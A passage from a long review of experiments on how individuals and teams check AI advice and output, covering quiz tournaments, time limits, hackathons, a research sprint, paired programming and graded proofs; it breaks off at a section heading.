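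The paper's detailed results do not support its claim that over-reliance rose above 10% when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. They show no over-reliance in the 421 cases where the AIs agreed and the team had started with the right answer. The 12.9% rate comes from 62 cases where neither AI supported the team's right answer, and the errors seem to have occurred when the AIs gave two different wrong answers.

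One researcher also watched recordings of the matches and noted how teams reached a decision when they changed their answer. The table covers 682 decisions in which the players or at least one AI had the right answer.

| Basis for the choice | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both AIs agreed | 375 | 100% |
| Players' own knowledge | 231 | 90.9% |
| An AI's explanation | 30 | 83.3% |
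| No clear basis | 22 | 50.0% |
| An AI's reputation | 13 | 69.2% |
| An AI's stated confidence | 11 | 54.5% |

The 100% figure overstates accuracy because the table leaves out questions that everybody got wrong. Still, players' own knowledge was a much better way to settle a disagreement than the AIs' confidence scores. Explanations helped most when they cited specific clues from the question, which players could check against what they knew. But players also favoured explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated the question's wording, which were weak signs of a right answer.

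Teams improved with practice. When the AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. They had frequent feedback on which AIs were reliable, but a group preparing a briefing may never get such feedback.

### Deciding when an AI may answer alone

In the other part of the game, a moderator read out questions whose clues went from hard to easy. Any player or AI could interrupt with an answer, without discussion. If that answer was wrong, the team lost five points and could not answer that question again. Between questions, a team could mute an AI for the rest of the game but would still see its suggestions in the discussion rounds.

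Teams that left an AI unmuted accepted that it could answer for them before anyone had checked its answer. After the opening of a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. Teams gained 79% of what they could have gained with perfect foresight, but their timing was poor. They muted too late 73% of the time, too early 18% and at the best moment 9%. The early mutings came 9.8 questions too soon on average, about half a game. These figures are estimates because nobody can know whether a human would have answered correctly if an AI had not interrupted first.

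An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it, so teams often learned that an AI was unreliable by losing points. Analysts could avoid some similar losses by checking a sample of an AI's findings before deciding which kinds of findings to let through.

### How much agreement among AIs is worth

Quiz teams treated agreement between their AIs as a strong signal. The value of agreement depends on how accurate the AIs are and whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose three AIs answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three will agree on 37% of questions and be right on 93% of those. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 70% of the time. The dissenting vote cancels one of the other two, so the group knows no more than if it had asked a single AI.

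With five such AIs, a four-to-one majority is right 93% of the time, but a three-to-two majority is again right only 70% of the time. Agreement is weaker evidence when the AIs make the same errors, as language models often do.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people, each working alone, to predict someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. Participants gave an answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs in turn, and then decided. Each AI was right on 70% of the test cases.

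Three AI advisers improved accuracy compared with one, but five did not improve it further. The AIs were simple prediction models trained on the same data, so they probably shared some errors, and participants with five advisers had more to read. High agreement among the AIs led people to rely too much on the advice. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

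Given the arithmetic above, becoming more cautious after one dissent makes sense for a panel of three, but less so for a panel of five, where four against one can still be strong evidence. When the panel splits, a group could also have another person check the item instead of trying to work out which AI sounds more convincing.

### Teams whose members know different things

Discussion should be most useful when each member knows something the others don't. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) created that situation in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* with 215 students in 81 teams. Each team had to choose the best of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only 24 of the 40 facts, and the facts that all team members saw made the best candidate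 look worse than the rest.

Students had ten minutes to memorise their facts and up to 30 minutes to discuss the choice. Some teams could also consult a GPT-3.5 chatbot but were not told how much information it had.

| Team | Chatbot's information | Teams choosing the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Three students | No chatbot | 7 of 25 |
| Three students | All 40 facts | 19 of 28 |
| Two students | The 24 facts a third student would have had | 8 of 28 |

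In the last arrangement, the chatbot's facts were true, but its recommendation was wrong because it lacked the facts that only the students had. Checking the chatbot's facts would not have exposed the mistake, just as checking the four analysts' list of findings would not reveal a document the AI had overlooked.

The students did become suspicious of the partly informed chatbot. Teams accepted its recommendation in 9 of 22 recorded discussions, compared with 19 of 24 for the fully informed one. But rejecting bad advice did not lead them to the right candidate. They mostly chose the candidate they had preferred before the discussion, and all eight teams that chose correctly had a member who had favoured the best candidate from the start.

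Teams with the partly informed chatbot mentioned 58% of the facts that only one member held, compared with 39% for teams without a chatbot, so a lack of discussion does not fully explain the problem. Teams with the fully informed chatbot mentioned 79%. Teams of two may have found the task harder for other reasons, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the chatbot's missing information.

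Teams that got the chatbot to list all its information chose correctly more often than other teams only when the chatbot had the full information. With the fully informed chatbot, 18 of the 22 teams that obtained its complete list chose correctly, compared with one of the six that did not. With the partly informed one, 5 of the 22 teams that obtained the list chose correctly, compared with 3 of the 6 that did not. Teams decided for themselves what to ask, so more careful teams may account for some of the first difference. Even so, it would be sensible for a group to ask an AI which documents it has used before asking for its recommendation.

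### When discussion exposes an error

The four group experiments differed in what members could contribute and how long they had.

| Experiment | Members answered before seeing AI advice | Members had knowledge the AI might lack | Limit on discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, 2023 | No | Little | None, but removal after two idle minutes |
| Devil's advocate, 2024 | Yes | Little | None, but removal after two idle minutes |
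| Quiz tournaments, 2025 | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| Choosing a pilot, 2025 | Yes | Yes, with the partly informed chatbot | 30 minutes |

Discussion seems most likely to expose an AI's error when a member has a reason for doubt that did not come from the AI, and the others can judge that reason. The quiz players often had such a reason because they knew the subject. The groups predicting reoffending rarely did, and some used the AI's advice to settle their arguments. The students choosing a pilot had the missing facts between them but often failed to put them together.

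Members who answer before seeing the AI's advice have a record of where they disagreed with it. Answering first can also make them stick with a mistake, as seems to have happened with the quiz teams whose wrong answer one AI confirmed. None of these experiments compared groups that answered first with groups that saw the advice first, and the participants and tasks differed too much for a comparison across studies to show which order works better.

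They also don't show what happens when a group is running out of time. Deferring to the AI is the quickest way to end an argument, so a deadline could make it more tempting. A group can guard against this by agreeing beforehand to check any disputed finding against its source or, if there is no time, to mark it as disputed in the briefing.

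## The same check with and without a time limit

Almost all the experiments that compare short time limits with longer ones tested people working alone with an AI that could make mistakes. In another experiment, people verified figures extracted from company reports. It had no time limit but measured a different obstacle to checking.

### Solving puzzles against a timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. Each puzzle showed an alien's symptoms and the rules linking symptoms to medicines, which was all participants needed to check the AI's recommendation. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a valid but second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. A second-best medicine earned half a point, so someone who always followed the AI would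 have scored 70%.

In the main experiment, 316 people solved puzzles for 20 minutes. Half saw no timer, and the others saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, which turned red at zero but did not stop them. Some participants had no AI, some saw its advice along with the puzzle, and some saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. A mixed group got one of these three arrangements at random on each puzzle. The researchers counted giving the AI's answer as over-reliance when that answer was wrong or second-best.

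| AI advice | Score without / with timer | Seconds per puzzle without / with timer | Over-reliance without / with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Shown after own answer | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |
| Mixed | 73% / 73% | 76 / 54 | 50% / 44% |

People who saw the advice with the puzzle worked almost twice as fast under the timer, and their scores barely fell. But they followed significantly more of the faulty advice. The scores don't reflect this because people who follow an AI more often also follow more of its good advice.

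Over 100 puzzles, about 40 recommendations would be faulty. At the rates in the table, people under the timer would follow about 24 of these if they saw the advice immediately and about 18 if they answered first. Answering first would take about 23 minutes longer, or roughly four minutes for each faulty recommendation they didn't follow as a result. The score would hardly change, since people who reject bad advice may still get the puzzle wrong.

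An earlier experiment, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without a timer and showed no significant rise in over-reliance. Participants who had worked under the timer kept working fast after it disappeared. A team that has just finished a rushed job might likewise check the next one hastily, even with more time.

Some people relied on the AI much more than others, and how much they relied on it in the first ten minutes predicted how much they did in the next ten. Personality questionnaires did not reliably predict this. Under the timer, people who relied heavily on the AI scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw its advice at once and 70% when they had to answer first. Other participants did about as well either way and were usually faster when they saw the advice at once. This suggests asking only heavy users of the advice to answer first, and only on hard items, but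 the comparison was exploratory and used only the mixed group, which had roughly 45 people under the timer.

### Time before and after the advice

A time limit can also make people follow an AI less. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied the time people had to form a first answer and the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's answer. People followed the AI more when they had more time to reconsider. Shortening the time for the first answer had different effects on different tasks. Participants generally stuck to their first answers.

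One possible explanation is that people in a hurry keep the answer they already have, which is the AI's if it was on the screen from the start and their own if they answered first. The alien puzzle results only partly fit this explanation, because over-reliance also rose slightly among people who answered first.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether more time helps people move away from an AI answer they have already seen. In the study, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case and could not move on early. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants disagreed with these planted errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

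Participants disagreed with about 10% of the 28 predictions without planted errors at every time limit, so extra time did not make them more likely to disagree in general. But the planted errors probably exaggerate how much time helps. The AI had originally got those cases right, so the facts on the screen tended to point to the correct answer. About seven of the other 28 predictions were genuine errors. Participants disagreed too rarely to have caught more than about 40% of those, and more time did not noticeably help.

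### More time for cases where the AI is unsure

When time is limited, it seems sensible to spend more of it where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues worked out that this is the best policy when extra time improves accuracy on cases where the AI has low confidence but not on cases where it has high confidence. People should then spend the minimum time on high-confidence cases and the rest on low-confidence ones.

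The researchers tested the policy with 479 people and 40 cases, half of them low-confidence. Under the policy, participants got 25 seconds for each low-confidence case and 10 for each high-confidence one, an average of 17.5. One group also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. Two comparison groups had the same average time per case. One had a constant limit, and the other had the long and short limits assigned at random. Participants could see three facts that the AI lacked, which gave them a chance to correct it.

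| Group | All cases right | Right when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant time | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Time by confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Time by confidence, with confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |
| People without the AI, 25 seconds each | 61.9% | 61.8% |

Giving people more time on cases where the AI was uncertain made almost no difference unless they also saw its confidence. No group saw the AI's confidence while working under the same time limit for every case, so seeing its confidence may have been enough to produce the improvement without extra time. Even with extra time and the AI's confidence, participants did much worse on these cases than people who had never seen the AI's prediction.

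The AI's confidence was also a weak guide to its errors. Its overall accuracy implies that about ten of the 20 low-confidence predictions and six of the 20 high-confidence ones were wrong, so the flagged low-confidence half contained about 62% of the errors. In the first section's calculation, that was roughly the break-even point for checking a flagged half twice, if each checker catches 40% of errors.

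As a side effect of the policy, people who did not know why they got more time for low-confidence cases agreed with the AI on 84% of high-confidence cases, while the comparison groups agreed on 88%. The researchers suspect that spending so long on the AI's worst cases made it look less reliable than it was.

### Bonuses, penalties and deadlines

Offering money for accuracy is another way to encourage careful checking. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an initial answer, saw an AI's answer, and then gave a final one. They earned 50 cents for each right answer. In one round they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, and in another they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds.

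With the penalty, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's answer, but their accuracy was largely unchanged. Accuracy fell under the time limit. Participants averaged 20 seconds per timed review, compared with about 30 otherwise, so they rushed even though they had time left. One participant said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

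Haduong and Smith conclude that time pressure made people worse at telling good advice from bad. Their averages mostly fit that conclusion, but in their statistical models the type of pressure significantly predicted only accuracy, not the two measures of reliance. The task also gave people little to check, since there was no source to consult. In earlier research, unaided readers had identified such reviews correctly only 55% of the time. A penalty may help more in tasks where extra effort can reveal the answer.

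### Pathologists and people using language models

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with an AI two weeks later. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown.

Without the AI, the average error rose from 13.6 percentage points to 15.3 under the countdown. With the AI, it was 11.7 without a countdown and 12.2 with one, so the AI improved the estimates overall. But the experts gave its advice more weight when rushed. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. More experienced participants gave the advice less weight.

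Wrong advice appeared to overturn a correct judgment equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each condition. A judgment counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA testing. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the risk when the AI was wrong must have been higher. Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since no group repeated the task without it.

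The overturned estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 points without it. The researchers take this as a sign that time pressure made the errors more severe. But with only 19 cases in each condition and widely varying errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the pathologists, looked at cases where the expert's first estimate was wrong. Experts followed the AI more when its advice was close to their mistaken estimate. Time pressure seemed to weaken this tendency, even though it increased reliance on the AI overall.

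These tasks took seconds, whereas the four analysts have to read documents. The closest experiment to their work is in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026). Its 393 participants were given a civic decision and a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and asked to write an essay justifying their choice. They had 10 or 30 minutes, with access to a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

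People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when given 10 minutes, but when given 30 minutes they wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of people who began alone but did little for the others. A longer deadline may therefore not lead to more checking if a team starts from an AI summary. However, the essay scores reflected the quality of people's reasoning, not how many AI errors they caught. Participants' ratings of their own thinking barely differed between conditions, so a team could not rely on its members to notice the effect.

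The results of Cao and colleagues suggest that not every kind of time limit increases reliance on AI, but some researchers now treat the link between time pressure and reliance as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how much programmers rely on AI tools, and validates it by checking that scores are higher with a one-hour limit than with four hours.

### When reporting an error takes extra work

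Even without a deadline, people may avoid reporting errors if reporting them creates work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to verify greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants saw each figure above the table it came from and marked it correct or incorrect. Some also had to enter the right value for any figure they marked incorrect. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves, and they scored the last seven of ten tables, four of which had wrong figures.

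People who had to supply a correction flagged fewer figures. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, though the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to flag figures without making them less accurate overall.

Whether that matters depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If an analyst wrongly flags a correct finding, the team loses a few minutes, but a missed error ends up in the briefing. Since most of the analysts' findings are correct, a rule that discouraged flagging could raise their accuracy while letting more errors through.

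About 1,200 participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate, although they rejected more correct figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. But scepticism helped partly because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. If the AI were mostly reliable, equally sceptical people would reject more correct figures for each error they caught.

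A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, nor did making the first three figures all correct or all incorrect. The kind of error mattered much more. People caught 82% of spelling and digit errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules.

### Three reasons for skipping a check

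People may skip a check because they don't have time for it. The best evidence is that people caught more of the planted errors in the student predictions when they had longer. So giving each person more time or fewer items should help.

A check may also take more time than it seems worth. If each check takes six minutes and catches 70% of errors, and one finding in ten is wrong, a team spends about 86 minutes for every error it catches. If only one in fifty is wrong, it spends more than seven hours. Skipping checks on a reliable AI can therefore be reasonable, unless an error would do serious damage. Having to correct every flagged figure also makes reporting an error more work, even without a deadline. When checking seems to take more effort than it is worth, the team needs to make checking and reporting easier, or make clear why an error would matter.

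Finally, people may not know that a check is needed. In the emissions experiment, they spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds). Explanations can make this worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which had no time limit, people followed an AI more when it gave explanations, and much of the increase came on wrong predictions. The most persuasive explanations also led to the slowest responses, without improving accuracy. More time or a larger bonus is unlikely to help someone who sees no reason to doubt the output. A low-confidence label or training in the rules that people misunderstand might help.

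A team can get some idea of which reason applies by looking at how people use their time. The hotel-review participants finished with ten seconds to spare, so a longer limit would probably not have helped much by itself. Haduong and Smith suspect the clock made the participants anxious.

### What may apply to groups

Members who check separately are in much the same position as the people in these experiments, so they would probably also follow more faulty advice if they were short of time and saw it before forming a view. Asking them to answer before they see the advice should help some of them, and the group can estimate in advance how many extra minutes this will take.

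In a group, flagging an error can start an argument that takes up several people's time, which might discourage flagging even more than having to type in a correction does. But a group can also divide the work. Beck and colleagues suggest having some people judge whether figures are correct and others fix the ones flagged as wrong, but they did not test this.

They also did not test whether a sceptic and an enthusiast make a better pair than two people with similar attitudes. The sceptic might catch errors that the enthusiast accepts. Dividing checking time according to the AI's confidence is also untested in groups. A high-confidence label could lead every member to check the same wrong finding less carefully.

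A deadline's effect on social loafing is also unclear. Members might work harder because nobody can risk leaving a job to a colleague, or each might assume that someone else has checked the items they skipped.

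## Teams using AI assistants in a research sprint and a hackathon

Two studies published in 2026 looked at teams that used AI assistants under a real deadline. One observed a 100-minute research sprint, and the other interviewed people who had taken part in a 28-hour hackathon. All the teams at each event had the same time limit, and neither study had a control group, so neither can show whether the AI or the deadline changed how much people checked. They are more useful as accounts of what teams do when nobody has decided who checks what.

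### A research paper in 100 minutes

*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* describes a session that Sankaran and Banerjee, of Microsoft, held with twelve applied AI researchers from one organisation. Three teams of four had to produce an empirical paper on how to track a research idea as it develops and find the gaps in it. They could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot, and divide the work as they liked. Each of the five stages (ideation, design, execution, analysis and writing) had a hard cutoff. A silent observer followed each team and noted its exchanges with the AI and what the team did with the answers.

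In the first ten minutes, at least one team let Claude choose its research question without openly deciding to. About half an hour in, Team 1 barred AI from designing its experiment. Sankaran and Banerjee explain that this was the one stage where the team could not have recovered from a wrong answer. Team 2 tried adversarial prompting, found it didn't work well in the time available, and switched to direct requests. The researchers count both changes as corrections, but only Team 1's clearly reduced its use of AI.

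Members of Team 3 spent some of the session waiting for colleagues to pick a dataset. In a survey during the session, the team reported having no time to absorb the AI's results and make informed decisions about them. The other two teams made similar complaints in the closing debrief, but they had been asked to describe their moment of greatest friction, which invites complaints. Two teams said they had carried on without checking their work.

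While the teams worked, a pipeline wrote a complete draft on the same problem without human help. Nobody scored the quality of that draft or of the teams' work, so the session doesn't show how many errors remained in either.

### The 27 missing outcomes

The observers logged 33 AI interactions. Teams accepted one output unchanged and modified five, and the observers logged no rejections. They recorded no outcome for the other 27 interactions.

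Teams may have checked or discarded some of the 27 outputs with blank outcomes, because an observer could record an outcome only when the team visibly made a decision. If a researcher privately compared an answer with a published paper and then discarded it, the outcome would be blank. It would also be blank if the team put off its decision, or if the observer was too busy following four people to record it. The log probably missed whole interactions too, since it lists only 33 for twelve people over 100 minutes, or fewer than three each.

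The six recorded outcomes are also too few to show that teams rarely rejected AI output. Even if teams rejected 39% of it, a random sample of six outcomes would include no rejections about one time in twenty. These six were not a random sample, because they were the decisions an observer happened to see.

To measure verification, the observers would have had to note whether anyone opened a source, reran an analysis or compared the answer with other evidence. Even a complete log would not have been enough, because people can accept an answer with or without checking it.

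### Output arriving faster than a team can evaluate it

Sankaran and Banerjee call the teams' main difficulty a *consumption bottleneck*, meaning that AI produces output faster than the team can evaluate it.

Suppose each of four researchers gets an AI answer every ten minutes, and each answer takes ten minutes to verify. In 100 minutes they receive 40 answers, and verifying them all would take 400 minutes, which is all the working time the four have combined. If they spend half that time checking, they can verify 20 answers. If a faster model then doubles the number of answers, they can verify only a quarter of them in the same time. A team can check a larger share by asking the AI for less, as Team 1 did when it designed its own experiment.

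The length of an answer is a poor guide to how long it will take to check. *Managing Verification Debt* notes that a brief answer may rest on an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. A team that allocates checking time by page count could therefore run out of time while checking a single sentence.

Teams in the sprint also lost time copying material between Claude Code and the shared workspace, when they could have been evaluating it. Better software could fix that without anyone having to check faster.

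### Private sessions and a single editor

The researchers used AI in sessions that their teammates could not see. A teammate might see an answer without seeing the question, the assumptions behind it or the alternatives the researcher had rejected. In Team 2, Claude drafted a summary of the hypothesis with so many unexplained acronyms that other members struggled to understand it.

In Team 1, one member merged everyone's output, "subjectively" in the team's words. That person had to settle any disagreements, possibly without the evidence to do it well. For example, two sections that define a term differently may seem to agree when they don't. The people who wrote them could spot the conflict by reading the merged draft, but by then there may be little time left to fix it.

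When the researchers asked the three teams what they would change, all three wanted to work through the stages together instead of in parallel. None asked for a stronger model. Working together would let everyone see each decision, but the team would lose the time it saves by dividing the work.

Sankaran and Banerjee acknowledge that unclear roles, unpractised workflows and the short deadline, rather than AI, might explain these problems. A team of four writing a paper in 100 minutes would probably struggle to combine its work even without AI.

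### Checking code at a hackathon

The hackathon participants described more checking. In September 2025, 90 people in ten teams spent 28 hours building AI-themed projects at an event in central Europe. Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte interviewed four of them, each from a different team, for *Quick Build, Careful Check?*. All four said their team had no rules for using AI and that members used it individually, but they also said they wanted to check or adjust the AI's output before using it.

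A computer science student usually asked AI for small pieces of code that were easy to review, but let it write larger ones under the deadline and was later afraid of not being able to explain every part. A software engineer could spot the AI's mistakes in familiar work, but often could not tell whether it was right when working on an unfamiliar data science problem.

A robotics student said his team always edited the AI's code because the AI had repeatedly made things up. He also warned that AI might delete or rewrite the comments that teammates relied on to understand the code. The fourth participant, another software engineer, described reading code line by line. That team also compared answers from two models.

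Some of these practices don't fully verify the AI's output. Editing code shows that somebody has looked at it, but running it on cases with known answers is a better test of whether it works. Comparing two models' outputs can expose an error only if the models don't both make it.

The computer science student needed more time or less code to review. More time might not have helped the engineer, who needed a colleague with a stronger mathematical background. If everyone checks only their own AI output, a team can't pass an item to the person best able to judge it.

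The interviews may overstate how much checking the teams did. The participants had volunteered through the organisers, and they were describing their own conduct at an event where judges gave credit for skilful use of AI. Each team's account also came from one member, who may not have known what the others did. Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte suggest that future studies collect logs of prompts and responses.

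### The same students alone and in teams

Neither event shows whether people check AI output less in a team than alone, but a study of a university data analytics course comes closer. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the same 96 students after three individual and three team assignments over a semester. When students used a language model, 59.5% said they had run tests on its output in individual assignments, compared with 20.5% in team assignments. The share who did not verify the output at all was higher in teams, at 8.1% compared with 3.7%.

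The difference in tasks explains little of the drop in testing. The first team assignment involved no coding, so there was less to test, but the other two involved substantial coding, and the paper's figures imply that only about 22% of the students who used a model in those two ran tests.

Nizamani and colleagues suggest that students may have expected someone else to catch the errors. This would resemble the social loafing in the chemical-plant experiments, but division of labour could produce the same numbers. If one member of a five-person team tests everybody's code, only 20% of the team will report running tests. The survey covered students' own checking but not how much of each team's code went untested. It also had no controlled time limit.

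### One AI user in a pair, or two

If private AI sessions divide a team, giving the AI to only one member might help. In *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity*, Han and Ren (2025) had 60 pairs of Chinese university students write short press releases, with up to 45 minutes for each. Every pair wrote the first release without AI. For the second, 40 pairs had one member who could use the chatbot Kimi, and in the other 20 pairs both members could use it. Marketing professionals rated the releases without knowing which pairs had used AI.

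| Who could use AI | Pairs | Quality (1 to 7) | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (first task) | 60 | 4.98 | 30.5 |
| One member | 40 | 5.65 | 10.0 |
| Both members | 20 | 5.25 | 15.2 |

The comparison with no AI is weaker because the no-AI task always came first and concerned a different product. Pairs may have improved with practice or found the second product easier to write about. The comparison between one user and two is fairer because the researchers randomly assigned pairs to those conditions, and pairs in both did the same task. Han and Ren also warn that students lack workplace experience and that 72% of their participants were women.

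Pairs with one AI user expressed more disagreement and tension, and one member tended to ask most of the questions. Han and Ren argue that the disagreement brought out a wider range of views and so improved the writing. They measured that range by how much the content of the two members' speech differed. But if one person reads out the AI's suggestions and the other asks about them, their speech will differ even if they hold the same views.

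The member without AI could be a useful checker, because their partner has to explain where a claim came from. This experiment did not test that idea, since the raters judged writing, content and originality, and nobody counted factual errors. Most pairs also finished well within the limit, so the results provide little evidence about checking when time runs short.

### Requiring pairs to use AI together

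Making people use AI together can also leave them with less time for the work. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. They worked in 194 pairs, with 30 minutes each to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the business. Half the pairs could use Copilot however they liked. The others had to meet by video, talk through the plan, and then ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript.

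Documents from the pairs that had to work jointly averaged 10.68 points out of 22, compared with 15.63 for the others. The joint pairs were also more likely to produce no document (26.8% against 4.1%).

The researchers admit several problems with the comparison. All the pairs using the joint method worked in the afternoon, and all the other pairs worked in the morning. The joint group's average also leaves out the many pairs that produced nothing. An AI model graded the documents and tended to favour longer ones, and the joint documents averaged 454 words, compared with 740 for the others. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from about five points to 3.3.

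Of the 62 joint pairs that produced a document and could be classified, 23 were unable to meet as instructed. But the 22 that met and used Copilot together still averaged only 12.5, so being unable to meet does not seem to explain the whole gap.

The experiment suggests that a compulsory joint step can take up a large share of the time available for a short task. A ten-minute meeting uses a third of a pair's time on a 30-minute task. The experiment tested a way of drafting, so it does not show that checking AI output together is a bad idea.

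### Shared AI sessions

Sankaran and Banerjee propose that teams share the context of their AI sessions, so that teammates can see what a colleague asked the AI and the assumptions behind its output. They predict that people would then reuse more of each other's AI output. But reuse alone is a poor measure of success, because it can also spread mistakes.

A small experiment gives some support for sharing. Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (*Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, 2026) gave ten pairs of computer science students three 17-minute programming tasks. Each pair shared an AI assistant in one task, worked together with a personal assistant each in another, and worked separately, each with an AI, in the third.

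| Measure | Shared AI | Personal AIs | Alone with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsible for understanding suggestions before using them (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 2.60 | 2.80 |
| Share of code written by AI | 1.4% | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| Found the AI disruptive (1 to 7) | 2.71 | 6.18 | 6.01 |
| Subtasks completed (of 3) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Students felt much more responsible when their partner could see the same AI conversation. But they used equally little AI-written code when each partner had a personal assistant, so having a partner seems to explain the reduction better than sharing the AI does. One pair that talked little still took 56% of its code from the AI, so having a partner did not always help. The differences in completed subtasks were not significant.

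The experiment did not measure how many wrong suggestions students caught, and students who feel responsible may still not check carefully. The assistant also gave hints before full solutions, so pairs using an ordinary coding tool might copy more.

Sharing a session also makes blind checks harder, because the whole team sees the AI's answer. A team could share its prompts and sources but ask a checker to read the sources before seeing the answer.

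Researchers could test shared sessions by planting two kinds of error in the AI's output. Some errors would contradict a source that any member could open. Others would be conflicts between sessions, such as one member's AI treating the data as monthly and another's treating it as yearly. If the problem is that members can't see the context in each other's sessions, teams with shared sessions should catch more of the conflicts than teams given the same amount of time with private sessions. They might do no better on the errors that contradict a source.

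### Fixed review points

The second proposal is to make teams stop at set points and evaluate AI output together, so that they don't postpone checking until no time is left. The sprint already had fixed stages with surveys between them, but nobody had to approve any output before the team moved on.

The most direct evidence comes from simulations. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports 1,482 sessions on data-analysis tasks from archaeology, in which language models played the human team members. An AI agent working alone scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding two simulated people without any structure lowered the score to 0.63.

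The researchers then had these teams record who knew what and what evidence the answer needed. The teams also chose which actions a named member had to approve. With both changes, the three-member teams scored 0.13 higher, at about 0.76. The AI working alone scored only slightly lower, and the gap is no bigger than the standard error of its score. The simulated people had no real deadline, so the experiment doesn't show whether approval is worth the time it takes from a human team.

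If a four-person team stops for three five-minute reviews in a 100-minute sprint, the reviews use 60 of its 400 working minutes. Five minutes is too short to verify most research claims, but it may be enough to decide which claims later work depends on and who should check them. A review before the experiment begins is probably more useful than one after the analysis, because an early error can invalidate everything that follows.

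Sankaran and Banerjee predict that review points will increase the share of AI output that passes a check visible to the whole team. That share could also rise if people approved more output without reading it. A better test would count the planted errors left in the final paper and the correct claims the team wrongly removed. Teams without review points should have the same total time and spend it as they choose.

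The researchers suggest first testing shared context and review points together, but this would not show which of them helped. Randomly giving teams one, both or neither would separate the effects, but would require far more than three teams. Suppose the AI's output contains ten planted errors and the number that teams catch has a standard deviation of two. To have an 80% chance of detecting that either remedy helps teams catch 1.5 more errors on average, the trial would need about 56 teams, or 224 people in teams of four.

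## Mathematicians checking AI-written proofs

In 2026 mathematicians checked AI-written proofs in three different ways. In February, volunteers examined proofs that people had posted online. In June, a panel of referees graded 39 proofs in a few days. In September and November, people used computer programs to check two enormous proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a machine can verify. All three cases involved a group and an AI that could make mistakes, and the February and June rounds also had deadlines. Nobody varied the size of the group or the time allowed, so the cases can't show how much either mattered.

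### Volunteers on a message board

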